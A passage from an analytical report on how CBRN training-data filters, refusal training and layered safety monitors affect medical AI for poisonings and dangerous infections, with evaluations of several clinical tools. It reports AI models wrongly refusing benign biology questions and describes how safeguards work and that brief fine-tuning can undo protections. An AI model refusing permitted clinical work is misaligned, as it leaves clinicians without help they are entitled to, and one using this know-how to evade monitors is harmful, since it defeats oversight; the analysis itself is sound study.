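| Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO | Gemma 3 27B | Not reported | No separate safety stage described |
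| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Apertus 70B | Not established, but outsiders can check the data | No separate safety stage described |
| Meditron-3 | Llama 3.1 | Not established; data not public | Not established |
| Aloe Beta | Llama 3.1 | Not established; data not public | Not established |

No model in the table has a base known to be unfiltered. Only the developers of Gemma and Llama could confirm whether those bases were filtered. O'Brien and colleagues also count Meta, which makes Llama, among the companies that have mentioned filtering, but the document they cite dates from 2025, after Llama 3.1 was released.

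Developers who build on Qwen or DeepSeek also need to ask whether the base model was filtered. A high score on a hazard test doesn't rule out a filter, since gpt-oss-120b scored high despite having one.

### What a medical developer inherits

A medical developer inherits the effects of any filter applied to its base model's training data, even if it doesn't know about the filter. Google's medical team and Theimer-Lienhard's group both built on Gemma 3, so both started with any gap in its data. Google's team could presumably have asked its colleagues what they removed, but Theimer-Lienhard's group, working outside the company, could not easily have done so.

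Refusals are different, because a medical developer can change them. After pretraining, Google trained Gemma 3 to avoid harmful answers, but Google Research says in its *MedGemma* announcement that developers keep full control over modifications. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing protections against tampering. A medical company whose model declined every question about sarin could therefore train it to answer.

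Restoring filtered knowledge takes much more data. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on 305 million tokens from research papers on the removed subject and still fell short of restoring the knowledge. MedGemma's medical questions total about 200 million tokens by the estimate above, and nearly all are on other subjects. This comparison is only a rough guide, because treatment facts may well be easier to teach than laboratory knowledge.

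Changing the model's refusals without adding the missing guidance could leave a doctor worse off, because the model would answer from whatever knowledge it has left, perhaps as plausibly and wrongly as Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model did about botulism. The company would have a good reason to add the guidance at the same time if it knew it was missing, so it matters whether the base model's developer reports a filter.

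### Would medical developers notice a gap?

Medical developers test their models a great deal, so they would probably notice if one lacked the knowledge to treat common poisonings, such as paracetamol overdose. For nerve agents or botulism, that depends on whether their tests cover them.

Google's text tests for MedGemma contain 12,116 questions. With the same assumed shares as before, about 120 would concern poisoning and two or three would concern nerve agents or organophosphates. Because those two or three would be spread over six tests, each with its own average, MedGemma could get them all wrong without Google seeing anything unusual in the scores.

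Google does publish one score closer to the filter's likely target, for MMLU's virology questions, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their general scores. MedGemma 27B got 53.6%, Gemma 3 27B got 51.2%, and OpenAI's o3 got 56.0%. GPT-4o got 58.4%, the second-highest of the nine models with a score, although its training data had gone through OpenAI's CBRN filters.

That could mean OpenAI's filters spared ordinary virology. But the test also seems poor at distinguishing models. Every model except the smallest Gemma scored between 51% and 60%, while the same models ranged from 64% to 93% on MedQA. Something about the virology questions appears to limit even the strongest models' scores, so the test might not reveal a modest loss of knowledge.

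Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a language model to label each item in their public question sets by setting, severity and specialty. Emergency care accounted for 15% of items and life-threatening cases for less than 9%. In their synthetic patient cases, they raised those shares to 38.7% and 31.8%, though the added emergencies don't necessarily include more poisonings. In the synthetic exam questions, the specialties they report as growing most were cardiology (from 3.7% to 32.7%) and pulmonology (from 2.9% to 32.2%).

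The developers also retrained the Apertus version without the questions based on clinical guidelines. Its average score on the medical tests rose slightly, from 53.8% to 54.3%, and its HealthBench score rose from 51.9 to 52.2. A judge comparing its answers with the original Apertus model's preferred them about as often as before. Apertus may already have learned what was in the guidelines, or the tests may not have covered it. Either way, a developer relying on these results would have had a reason to drop the guideline questions, the part of the data most likely to contain antidotes and isolation rules.

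Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found the shortage of emergencies by counting them. A developer who knew that its base model had a CBRN filter could do the same for toxicology and dangerous infections. The Meditron data already has specialty labels, so anyone could start that count without training another model.

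## OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Clinicians: looking answers up and blocking questions

A developer that finds a gap in its medical model's knowledge can train the model on the missing text or rely on retrieval. OpenEvidence, a search service for US clinicians, relies on retrieval, so filtering a base model's training data should affect its users less.

ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for licensed professionals, also looks up answers. But OpenAI runs its users' questions through safeguards designed to stop people from making biological and chemical weapons, and a question about sarin could trigger those safeguards.

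### How OpenEvidence turns a question into a cited answer

*OpenEvidence* (Paragi, 2026), an assessment for teaching hospitals in Louisiana, describes the service in some detail. It has not been peer reviewed, and much of its information about the technology comes from the company.

A clinician types a question into OpenEvidence in ordinary language. A central "conductor" model identifies the topic and sends the question to one of more than 160 specialty models. The service searches its library for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them, with citations in the text. The system rejects any answer it can't link to a source. The clinician can tap a citation to see the study's abstract or the guideline paragraph, according to the investment research firm Sacra. For harder questions, DeepConsult compares hundreds of studies, using about 100 times the computing power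 of an ordinary search.

OpenEvidence (2025) announced agreements with two leading medical journals, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Paragi also lists Cochrane's systematic reviews, US cancer guidelines and guidance from several specialist societies, including the American College of Emergency Physicians. The library holds more than 35 million publications.

None of the partners on that list specialises in poisoning. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* lists PubMed among the sources, and PubMed indexes many reviews of organophosphate poisoning, so OpenEvidence should find good material for a question about atropine. It's less certain that it searches government pages such as CHEMM's, or poison centre fact sheets. Sacra says the service searches only licensed content, but government guidance usually needs no licence, so a list of licensing deals wouldn't show whether OpenEvidence includes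 it.

Outsiders can't easily check this. UBC Wiki quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who couldn't get access because she has no National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number that identifies US health professionals. She therefore couldn't assess the sources or the precision of the search, even though such assessments are her job.

It is also unclear which model writes the answers. Sacra calls it "medical-tuned", which suggests a general model with further medical training. Paragi says the core models were trained only on licensed medical texts, but also says OpenEvidence uses its licensed content for retrieval and not to train a competing AI platform. This matters because only a model trained from scratch would be free of another developer's CBRN filter. OpenEvidence's *Security* lists Google Cloud and Vercel as its main hosts, but that doesn't identify the model, since a company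 can run almost any developer's model on rented computers.

### The man from the loading bay, with a search engine

Suppose the doctor treating the man from the loading bay already suspects a nerve agent. She asks how much more atropine to give and whether it is too late for an oxime. "Atropine", "oxime" and "nerve agent" are distinctive terms, so the search will probably return a relevant review. The model then only has to find the dose in the review, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could handle similar tasks nearly as well as their unfiltered one.

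Now suppose she doesn't suspect a poison and types that a man collapsed at work with pinpoint pupils, drooling and wheezing. The conductor has to recognise the kind of problem before the service fetches anything, so the model's own knowledge matters again. If it knows little about nerve agents, it may treat the question as one about asthma or an opioid overdose. A rule that rejects unsourced answers wouldn't catch this mistake, because the answer would correctly cite genuine pages about the wrong condition.

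A simple calculation shows how much depends on the search. Let s be the chance that the search finds the right page, a the chance of a correct answer with that page, and b the chance of a correct answer without it. Then

P(correct) = s · a + (1 − s) · b

A gap in the model's knowledge mostly lowers b, the chance of a correct answer when the search fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap lowers b from 60% to 30%, while a, the chance of a correct answer when the search succeeds, stays at 90%. If the doctor names the poison and s, the chance that the search succeeds, is 95%, the gap lowers the overall chance of a correct answer from 88.5% to 87%. If she gives only the signs and s is 40%, the overall chance falls from 72% to 54%. Both drops would be larger if the gap also made the search worse.

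OpenEvidence may have a partial remedy. It says its search uses a graph linking diseases, symptoms, drugs and biological pathways, which could connect pinpoint pupils and wheezing with organophosphates even if the language model didn't. However, Paragi found no independent audit of the graph and doubts that it handles complex questions as well as the description implies.

The doubts come from a test of OpenEvidence on MedXpertQA, the hard set of exam questions that Google also used for MedGemma. Each question had ten possible answers, and two physicians marked the responses. OpenEvidence's standard search got 34% right at best, and its DeepConsult got 41%. MedGemma 27B scored 25.7% in Google's own test without looking anything up, so access to 35 million publications seems to have helped OpenEvidence less than one might hope. The comparison is loose because the two tests may have used different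 questions and Paragi couldn't find out how many OpenEvidence answered.

Neither version of OpenEvidence ever replied that it didn't know. The rule about rejecting answers with no source only requires that a source exist, and with 35 million publications there is nearly always something to cite. Multiple-choice questions also push a model to pick an answer, so OpenEvidence might say it doesn't know more often in ordinary use.

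Another study, at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts, looked at trainee doctors' use of OpenEvidence. Physicians who reviewed its output gave it 3.75 out of 4 for relevance, but only 1.95 for its effect on clinical decisions. Paragi takes this to mean that the service mostly confirms what a doctor already thinks. That is useful when the doctor is right, but it would do little for one who mistakes sarin poisoning for an opioid overdose.

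### Thin sources and real citations

Few cases of Novichok poisoning have been published, so even a perfect search might find only two or three papers on delayed symptoms. An answer based on them would look much like one based on two hundred. Sacra reports that the service uses colours to show how strong the evidence is, which should help if the colours are reliable. Paragi, however, warns that the model writes as confidently about rare conditions as about common ones.

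When the published literature has no answer, OpenEvidence can turn to Alexandria, a collection of more than 10 million observational studies drawn from health records and insurance claims. Alexandria's owner, Atropos Health, tested about 3,000 complex questions from physicians. Searching PubMed answered roughly 44% of them, and Alexandria gave usable answers to another 50.1%. That result would be impressive if independent researchers confirmed it, but Alexandria wouldn't help much with nerve agents, because hardly any patients in those records will have been exposed to one.

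OpenEvidence's citations seem to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave the service 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed no fabrications and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not check whether the references support OpenEvidence's answers, which a doctor giving an antidote needs to know. The service returned about 33 references per prompt, far more than a doctor could read while treating a patient who is struggling to breathe.

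The service can also lose information from a good source before writing the answer. A search engine of this kind normally cuts documents into short passages, but OpenEvidence's method isn't public. A dosing table separated from its heading might no longer show whether the doses are for adults or children. Guidance also changes, and a Quinnipiac University comparison for library users lists the currency of OpenEvidence's sources as "Unknown". UpToDate, an older reference service, prints the date each article was last updated.

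*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, calls the evidence heterogeneous. None of the results above is specific to poisoning, so they can show where a toxicologist's search might fail but not how often.

### Searching a toxicology database

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by searching a poisoning reference written by specialists. Merative, which sells the drug reference Micromedex and the poisons database POISINDEX, has added AI search to both. Clinicians can ask a question in their own words and get an answer with links to the entry it came from.

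Merative says in *The value of artificial intelligence in clinical toxicology* that AI search saves time and mental effort. Its main evidence is a timed trial in which AI search found the dose of penicillin G for *Amanita* mushroom poisoning faster than an experienced toxicology consultant did by hand. Merative gives neither the times nor the number of attempts, so this is a vendor's anecdote about one question. Finding a known dose in a database is also easier than deciding whether the patient should have the drug.

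Merative argues, plausibly, that the quality of the library matters most. It says good toxicology databases cover clinical effects, toxic amounts, treatment and which patients need admission. An entry like that is much closer to what the doctor needs than a passage from a journal article, and there are fewer irrelevant documents to search through.

Merative argues against general chatbots by citing a 2024 study that compared answers from ChatGPT-like systems with those from clinical toxicologists. The company reports that 15.8% of observers thought the AI answers had major errors or omissions and 3.3% found them unacceptable, but it leaves out how the same observers rated the toxicologists. The study also doesn't show how well AI search works over Micromedex.

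Better sources don't help a doctor who hasn't thought of poison. Merative's other two examples are a snakebite and a nurse checking the dose of acetylcysteine for an acetaminophen (paracetamol) overdose, so in all three examples the user already knows what happened to the patient. If the man's doctor believes he has asthma, she has no reason to open a poisons database. OpenEvidence has an advantage because she might well use it for any puzzling case.

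### ChatGPT for Clinicians and the safeguards behind it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026. It ran on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI said beat physicians' written answers on HealthBench Professional, a version of its health test (Optometry Times, 2026). The service is free to US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, according to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The list doesn't include registered nurses or paramedics, although a paramedic would probably be the first to reach the man from the loading bay.

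The assistant searches peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and "authoritative public health guidance", then cites what it finds. That guidance could include the CHEMM pages.

It is hard to tell whether the underlying model lacks knowledge that the search could supply. OpenAI says that it filters the training data for GPT-6 Astra, its strongest released model, "including to reduce personal information". That wording is consistent with a CBRN filter but doesn't confirm one. OpenAI did filter GPT-4o's data for CBRN material, and it would be odd to stop as the models became more capable.

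OpenAI has said much more about its refusals and classifiers. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that the company's monitors cover "all product surfaces" with frontier models, which, taken literally, includes the clinicians' edition. The most detailed recent description is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but it applies to Astra, which may not be the model clinicians are using on a given day.

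As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests that would help someone build a weapon, and to give only general answers about laboratory work that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation touches on sensitive biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, and can pause the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

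OpenAI also monitors accounts, and those that repeatedly seek practical help with dangerous work may face stricter blocking, suspension or a ban. A toxicologist who routinely asks permitted questions about poisons shouldn't be penalized, since OpenAI says it looks for malicious intent or repeated attempts to cross its limits. But it concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

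### What a medical licence changes

An outside company verifies a clinician's identity using her NPI and licence. OpenAI therefore knows more about her than about most users, and could in principle relax its biological limits for her. Its help page doesn't suggest that it does. The page describes verification as a requirement for using the product and doesn't mention biological safeguards.

OpenAI relaxes its limits for some organisations, on terms set out in its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. An applicant must show who it is, describe a research purpose that fits its mission, and have controls against misuse by its own staff. It must report any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. The approved uses may include "clinical and public-health work", so a teaching hospital or a public health agency could presumably qualify.

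A doctor can't get this approval by herself, let alone while a patient is convulsing. Approval also doesn't remove every limit. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar scheme for selected institutions, in which the models give fuller answers about dual-use work but still block anything that would help make a weapon. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI restricts a separate biology model further, to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

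These programmes resemble the structured access that Li and colleagues proposed, but they select users for their research. That makes some sense, because they mostly release help with laboratory work, which an emergency physician seldom needs. A medical licence is also weak evidence that a request is safe, because it shows that someone may treat patients but not why they want to know about a toxin. The case for treating clinicians differently therefore depends on whether the ordinary safeguards hinder their work.

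*Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, commends OpenAI's approach but says the real test will be how it performs in practice. One question it leaves open is how trusted access will work.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many medical products run on another company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. OpenAI (2026) markets its health products partly as a way to "power custom clinical solutions". A vendor that builds one can write its own instructions and supply its own documents, but the model keeps OpenAI's refusal training, and OpenAI still screens the traffic. A poison centre's app could therefore fail to answer a question even when its database contains the answer.

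A fetched page on nerve agents may include the table of physical properties that a training filter would also have caught. If a classifier reads the page along with the doctor's question, the page could make a harmless question look more suspicious. This depends on what text the classifier receives and how well the safety reasoner distinguishes treating exposure from producing the agent.

OpenAI lets vendors attach a safety identifier to each request, so that if one user misbehaves, OpenAI can act against that user rather than the whole application. A hospital whose vendor doesn't use identifiers is presumably more likely to be affected by a stranger's misuse.

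Which questions get blocked also depends on the model a vendor chooses. GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest and fastest of the GPT-6 models, so it might appeal to a vendor answering thousands of routine questions. It resists misuse better than earlier models, but OpenAI notes that this may be partly because it refuses more requests in general, including legitimate ones. A vendor that runs gpt-oss on its own machines avoids OpenAI's monitors, but the model keeps its refusal training.

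Anthropic describes similar layers for Claude. It admits that such safeguards are hard to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests, and gives this as a reason for its research on removable modules. It gives a vetted biosecurity laboratory as an example of a user who might need the fuller model. It doesn't mention clinicians there, so it's unclear how Claude's safeguards treat a verified doctor.

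### How often the safeguards refuse harmless questions

OpenAI has measured wrongful refusals in biology. It sorted prompts from real use, attempts to break its safeguards and synthetic data into severe, dual-use and benign groups. It then scored how often the model answered severe and dual-use prompts safely, and how often it avoided refusing benign ones unnecessarily. These results are for the models alone, with the monitors switched off.

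SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, ran a separate test called BioTIER with the safeguards on and counted both outright blocks and replies that avoided the question. The table combines the two sets of results from OpenAI's system card.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe prompts handled safely, model alone | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use prompts handled safely, model alone | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
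| Benign prompts not wrongly refused, model alone | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmful requests refused, BioTIER | – | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests allowed, BioTIER | – | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra is clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing dangerous requests, but it also refuses more harmless ones. Without the monitors, the rate of wrongful refusals was 1.1% for Sol and 2.2% for Astra. In SecureBio's test, it was about 1% for Sol and 4.7% for Astra. The two tests used different prompts, so subtracting 2.2% from 4.7% doesn't show how many wrongful refusals the monitors add.

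OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests overall. This can be true despite the slight decline in biology, because biology makes up a small share of requests. A hospital that relied on the overall result would miss that decline, even though biology is the subject closest to response knowledge.

None of these figures measures how often the safeguards refuse clinicians. The benign prompts are about biology, and OpenAI doesn't report results for questions about patients separately. The prompts also leave out most of what is relevant to the man from the loading bay, whose poisoning is chemical. OpenAI prioritizes biology in its capability tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

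The two-stage monitor gives another reason not to borrow a rate from one group of questions for another. For a harmless question,

P(wrongly blocked) = P(flagged) × P(blocked, if flagged)

The fast classifier sorts by topic, so it will rarely flag a question about blood pressure but almost certainly should flag one that names sarin. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it flags 1% of ordinary medical questions and every question about nerve agents, and that the safety reasoner wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless questions it sees. The monitor would then block one ordinary question in 5,000 and one harmless nerve agent question in 50. The safety reasoner's errors therefore affect toxicology far more than the rest of medicine.

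Complaints from researchers suggest that wrongful blocks happen. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan says they couldn't get an answer about acidity inside infected cells. Someone who studies diabetes reports occasional blocks on "completely benign requests". Several researchers say they can't apply for trusted access because they pay for their own accounts. The thread doesn't show how often blocks happen, since people who have no trouble don't start threads like this. The posters also describe themselves as researchers, not clinicians with patients.

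One user in the thread who was blocked saw a notice that the content couldn't be displayed, with a suggestion to apply for trusted access.

Refusals can be hard to spot in test results. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, Astra scored 63.3%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. Anyone who tests a medical model on anthrax or sarin needs to record refusals separately, or they may mistake refusals for missing knowledge.

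### Borderline questions from a hospital

OpenAI would reply to worries about medicine that its safeguards target making and enhancing weapons, not treating their victims. Its examples support this, since it says the extra limits on biology and chemistry cover help with things like experiments on respiratory viruses or methods for producing toxins, and giving atropine involves neither.

The reply is convincing for most of what a clinician would ask, but some clinical questions come closer to what OpenAI's policy restricts. The table gives four examples, each with a judgement based on the stated policy. Nobody tested them in the product for this comparison.

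| Question from a hospital | What it resembles | Likely treatment under the stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| How much more atropine should a patient get if he is still wheezing? | Nothing of concern | Full answer |
| Could vapour from a patient's clothes harm our staff, and does it depend on the agent? | A question about how agents behave in the air | Probably a full answer on protection, perhaps less on the agents |
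| A patient with anthrax isn't improving on ciprofloxacin. Could the strain be resistant? | A question about drug resistance in a dangerous pathogen | Probably a full answer on treatment |
| Why can't our laboratory grow anything from a suspected plague sample? | Troubleshooting laboratory work on a dangerous pathogen | Perhaps only a general answer |

The question about clothes is harder than it looks because an agent's volatility matters to both hospital staff and a chemical attacker. A sensible safeguard would be based on the question's purpose and let the doctor have the information she needs, while a cruder one would be based on its subject.

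OpenAI's own account of the danger supports leniency here. The company thinks a would-be attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. A doctor with one patient usually needs only one or two answers, most of them already on a public website, so blocking her would do little for security.

The plague sample is the most likely of the four cases to fall under the policy, because OpenAI treats detailed troubleshooting of laboratory work as risky in the wrong hands. The hospital may not lose much, since ordinary US hospital laboratories that suspect plague should refer the sample to a public health reference laboratory. An answer that only told them to stop work and call one would be better for the patient and the laboratory's staff than a detailed guide to growing the bacteria.

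## Tests of medical AI on poisonings and dangerous infections

Doctors and computer scientists have tested AI systems on cases of poisoning, on hazardous chemicals, and on cases of anthrax, botulism and plague. These tests measure response knowledge much more directly than WMDP-Bio or HealthBench do. But none of them compares a filtered model with an unfiltered version of the same model, so they are better at showing how well a system performs than why it makes mistakes.

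### Recognising a case and recalling the treatment

Recognition means suspecting an agent that nobody has mentioned, based on the patient's signs and history, while recall means knowing the treatment once someone has named the agent. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. A doctor facing a rare poisoning needs recognition first.

The Medical Republic's *Clinical problem solving* describes a man with botulism who complained of a swollen tongue and trouble breathing. His doctors treated him for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The clue to botulism was that he often ate perishable food left at room temperature. He received antitoxin about 90 hours after he arrived, but it works best within 48 hours of the first symptoms, according to *Botulism*, an Australian case report. His doctors could have looked up the treatment in minutes, but only after they suspected the disease.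 By contrast, *Novichok agents* attributes the survival of Sergei and Yulia Skripal, who were poisoned with one of these agents, to their clinicians' diagnostic skill.

Recognition seems to be the weaker ability in current models. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 written cases, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis*. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models did better with comprehensive clinical information than when they had to list possible diagnoses from very little. Those cases covered general medicine, but an unexplained collapse is the kind of case that starts with very little information.

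### Anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox and viral haemorrhagic fever

Armitage tested whether models recognise Category A agents, which US authorities rank as the most serious bioterrorism threats. He used 18 written cases that experts had checked. Five described anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox and viral haemorrhagic fever, and the other 13 described different illnesses with similar signs. In December 2025 he asked four general models to list five possible diagnoses for each case in order of likelihood.

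Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro put the correct diagnosis first in all 18 cases, while ChatGPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1 each did so in 16. The lowest score on the five cases of dangerous Category A diseases was three, so ChatGPT 5.1, Grok 4.1 or both made both of their mistakes on those cases. When ChatGPT 5.1 was wrong, it still listed the right disease further down, which might be enough to make a doctor order the right test. Grok 4.1 didn't always list it.

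These are good results, but five cases are too few to establish much. A model that recognised only 55% of such patients would still get all five right about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Armitage also calls the conditions idealised, since a written case contains the relevant signs and leaves out most distractions.

Doctors have done worse than the models on similar material. In 2005, Cosgrove and colleagues gave physicians 16 written cases that mixed anthrax, botulism, plague and smallpox with common conditions that resemble them. The physicians correctly diagnosed 46.8% of the Category A diseases, and 79.0% after a teaching module. The models were tested on different cases, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a model can help without being perfect.

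Nguyen, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for Pandemics with Large Language Models*, used early case reports of COVID-19, mpox and Zika. They removed the words that gave away the diagnosis, then asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each patient had a disease of pandemic potential. Claude Sonnet 4 caught the most cases overall, and GPT-5 did poorly on mpox. The question itself was a strong hint. The team also measured only sensitivity, the share of true cases a model catches, so a model that answered yes for every patient would have scored 100%. Armitage's 13 look-alike cases guard against that problem.

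*Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs* reports the least encouraging results, which come from real first visits to clinics in Nigeria. The language models had to decide whether a patient's illness was viral, which affects quarantine and the use of antibiotics. They did worse than simple statistical models using a table of patient data, and retrieved documents helped them only modestly. This fits the earlier point about OpenEvidence, that a search helps less when the doctor has only signs to type in.

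### Rare poisonings

In *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures*, Brown, Schwab and colleagues (2026) gave seven systems 25 descriptions of patients with complex or rare poisonings. A panel of academic faculty chose the cases, and the team presented the results in May at Corewell Health, a hospital group in Michigan.

Perplexity, Gemini and OpenEvidence each diagnosed 24 of the 25 patients correctly, and the other four systems got 22 or 23. This two-case spread could easily be chance (p = 0.88 in the team's own test). The systems also scored from 84% to 100% on initial treatment plans.

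OpenEvidence's 96% is far above the 34% to 41% it scored on the hard exam questions in MedXpertQA. Perhaps the Corewell cases were easier than "complex or rare" suggests, or perhaps a written diagnosis earned credit more easily than a choice from ten options. Brown and colleagues had no doctors answer the same cases, so there is no human score for judging how hard they were. The abstract also doesn't name the 25 poisons, and a set of unusual overdoses would be a much weaker test of response knowledge than a set that included nerve agents and botulism.

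The team's comments on individual systems are more useful than the scores. DeepSeek and Gemini, which didn't link their answers to references, were more prone to unsupported recommendations. A system that the team calls "GPT 4.0" sometimes gave specific doses or antidote details that needed careful checking. A system can therefore score highly for treatment plans and still give unreliable doses, if the marker gives credit for naming the right drug.

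### Exam questions and official guidance

In *ChatGPT in Clinical Toxicology*, Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos (2023) tested ChatGPT's recall with a typical case of organophosphate poisoning and reported that it answered all their questions well. One textbook case can't establish reliability, but it suggests that a general model could already describe the basic treatment for the man from the loading bay, at least if he had swallowed or handled a pesticide.

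Nogué-Xarau, Ríos-Guillermo and Amigó-Tadin (2026), in *Toxicology questions in Spanish medical licensing exams (MIR)*, compared seven chatbots with clinical toxicologists on 44 questions from the 2019–2023 exams. The chatbots' median score was 41 out of 44 (93%), compared with 32 (73%) for the toxicologists. The chatbots took about a minute, and the toxicologists took 42 minutes.

The comparison doesn't show that the chatbots are better toxicologists. Licensing exams test what new doctors should remember, and a specialist may have had no reason to revise that material for years. The exams were also several years old by then, so the chatbots' training data could have included the questions and official answers. Exams also concentrate on poisonings that new doctors are likely to see.

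Choosing an answer is also easier than writing one. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) tested 24 models on UK government public health guidance, such as isolation rules. The best three, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o1, scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions, better than people who had done a quick web search. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 75%. They were also more accurate on guidance for the general public than on other guidance, including the professional guidance a hospital needs.

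Health workers don't know all of this material either. *Knowledge and preparedness of healthcare providers towards bioterrorism* reports how about 1,000 of them answered multiple-choice questions. While 76.8% knew that inhalation anthrax is the deadliest form of the disease, only 51.5% picked smallpox and plague as diseases that can spread from person to person, and 47.2% knew how to tell a smallpox rash from chickenpox. Getting either of the last two wrong could lead a hospital to isolate the wrong patients.

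### Hazardous chemicals in ChEmREF

*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025), a benchmark for emergency crews, is the closest of these tests to chemical weapon exposure. It draws on the Emergency Response Guidebook, a 400-page printed manual that US crews use at chemical spills. The manual lists 1,035 hazardous materials and gives advice on each, including protective clothing, first aid and evacuation distances. Every benchmark question about emergency response identifies the chemical, so the benchmark tests only recall.

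The team asked six models for advice on 100 randomly chosen chemicals. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each answer with the guidebook and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The models also answered 865 multiple-choice questions from practice quizzes on hazardous materials.

| Model | Emergency advice | Practice exam | Average relative error in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7% | 63.9% | 2.0 |
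| Med42 (medical, 70B) | 50.8% | 58.0% | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 50.7% | 60.0% | 5.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 25.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 |

The last column needs some explanation. For each quantity, Surana and colleagues took the difference between the model's number and the guidebook's and divided it by the guidebook's number:

error = |y − ŷ| / y

Here y is the guidebook's value and ŷ is the model's. The best model's average error was 2.0, which is the error when the guidebook lists an evacuation distance of 330 feet and the model gives 990. The models often left numbers out, and the values they gave tended to be far too high. That is usually tolerable for an evacuation distance but may not be for a drug dose.

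Medical training brought no clear advantage. Med42 scored almost the same as Llama 3.1 on advice and slightly worse on the exam. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because the team describes Med42 as a version of Llama 2, not Llama 3.1.

The low scores for advice may partly reflect difficulty in identifying the chemicals. The questions gave each chemical's structural name or a code, such as its molecular formula, whereas a crew would more often have a common name or the number on a placard. Some of the benchmark's codes are ambiguous. C₄H₁₀O, which Surana and colleagues use as an example elsewhere in the benchmark, is the formula of both tert-butyl alcohol and diethyl ether. A model could know the right response to both chemicals and still be marked wrong because it picked the wrong chemical.

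The models did worse on CBRN and chemical safety than on topics such as workplace safety. Filtering could explain the gap, but so could the fact that the CBRN questions were more technical. GPT-4o, the only model in the group whose developer has reported a CBRN filter, had the highest overall score.

### Ward round records for 256 poisoned patients

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp using the records of 256 patients with acute poisoning at Taihe Hospital in Hubei, China. For each patient, both models wrote the record that a senior physician in the emergency ward writes after first seeing a patient, which summarises the case and sets out the diagnosis and treatment. Three senior emergency physicians then scored all the records without knowing who or what had written them.

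The models worked from the patient's initial progress notes and an earlier record by another physician, so their task was mostly to summarise and extend what clinicians had already found. They didn't have to recognise an unsuspected poisoning, and they needed less recall than a doctor would without those records.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, out of 25 | 23.30 | 24.14 | 23.86 |
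| Current diagnosis, out of 5 | 4.43 | 4.69 | 4.86 |
| Treatment plan, out of 5 | 4.81 | 4.83 | 4.89 |
| Errors per record | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |
| Records with potential for permanent harm or worse | 5 | 8 | 2 |

DeepSeek had the highest total score and the most errors. It gained points for thorough lists of alternative diagnoses and careful discussion of the patient's prognosis, while the physicians did best on the actual diagnosis and treatment. Most of the models' extra errors were omissions, such as failing to mention changes in vital signs. In one case, GPT-5.1 ordered an ordinary level of nursing for a critically ill patient who needed the highest.

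Zhu and colleagues report that high-harm records were significantly more common among the models' records (P = .02), but a standard chi-square test on their counts of 5, 8 and 2 records out of 256 gives a P value of about .16, so the difference could be due to chance. They also report no significant difference in average harm (P = .38), but the averages and spreads they publish imply a very clear one, with the physicians' records the safest. The models' records were probably somewhat more dangerous on average, but 15 high-harm records seem too few to show whether the worst errors were also more common.

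Drugs had poisoned 110 patients and pesticides had poisoned 48. Another 31 had been exposed to biological toxins, which in an ordinary emergency ward are more likely to come from snakebites or poisonous mushrooms than from botulism.

### DeToxR, a model trained to identify poisons

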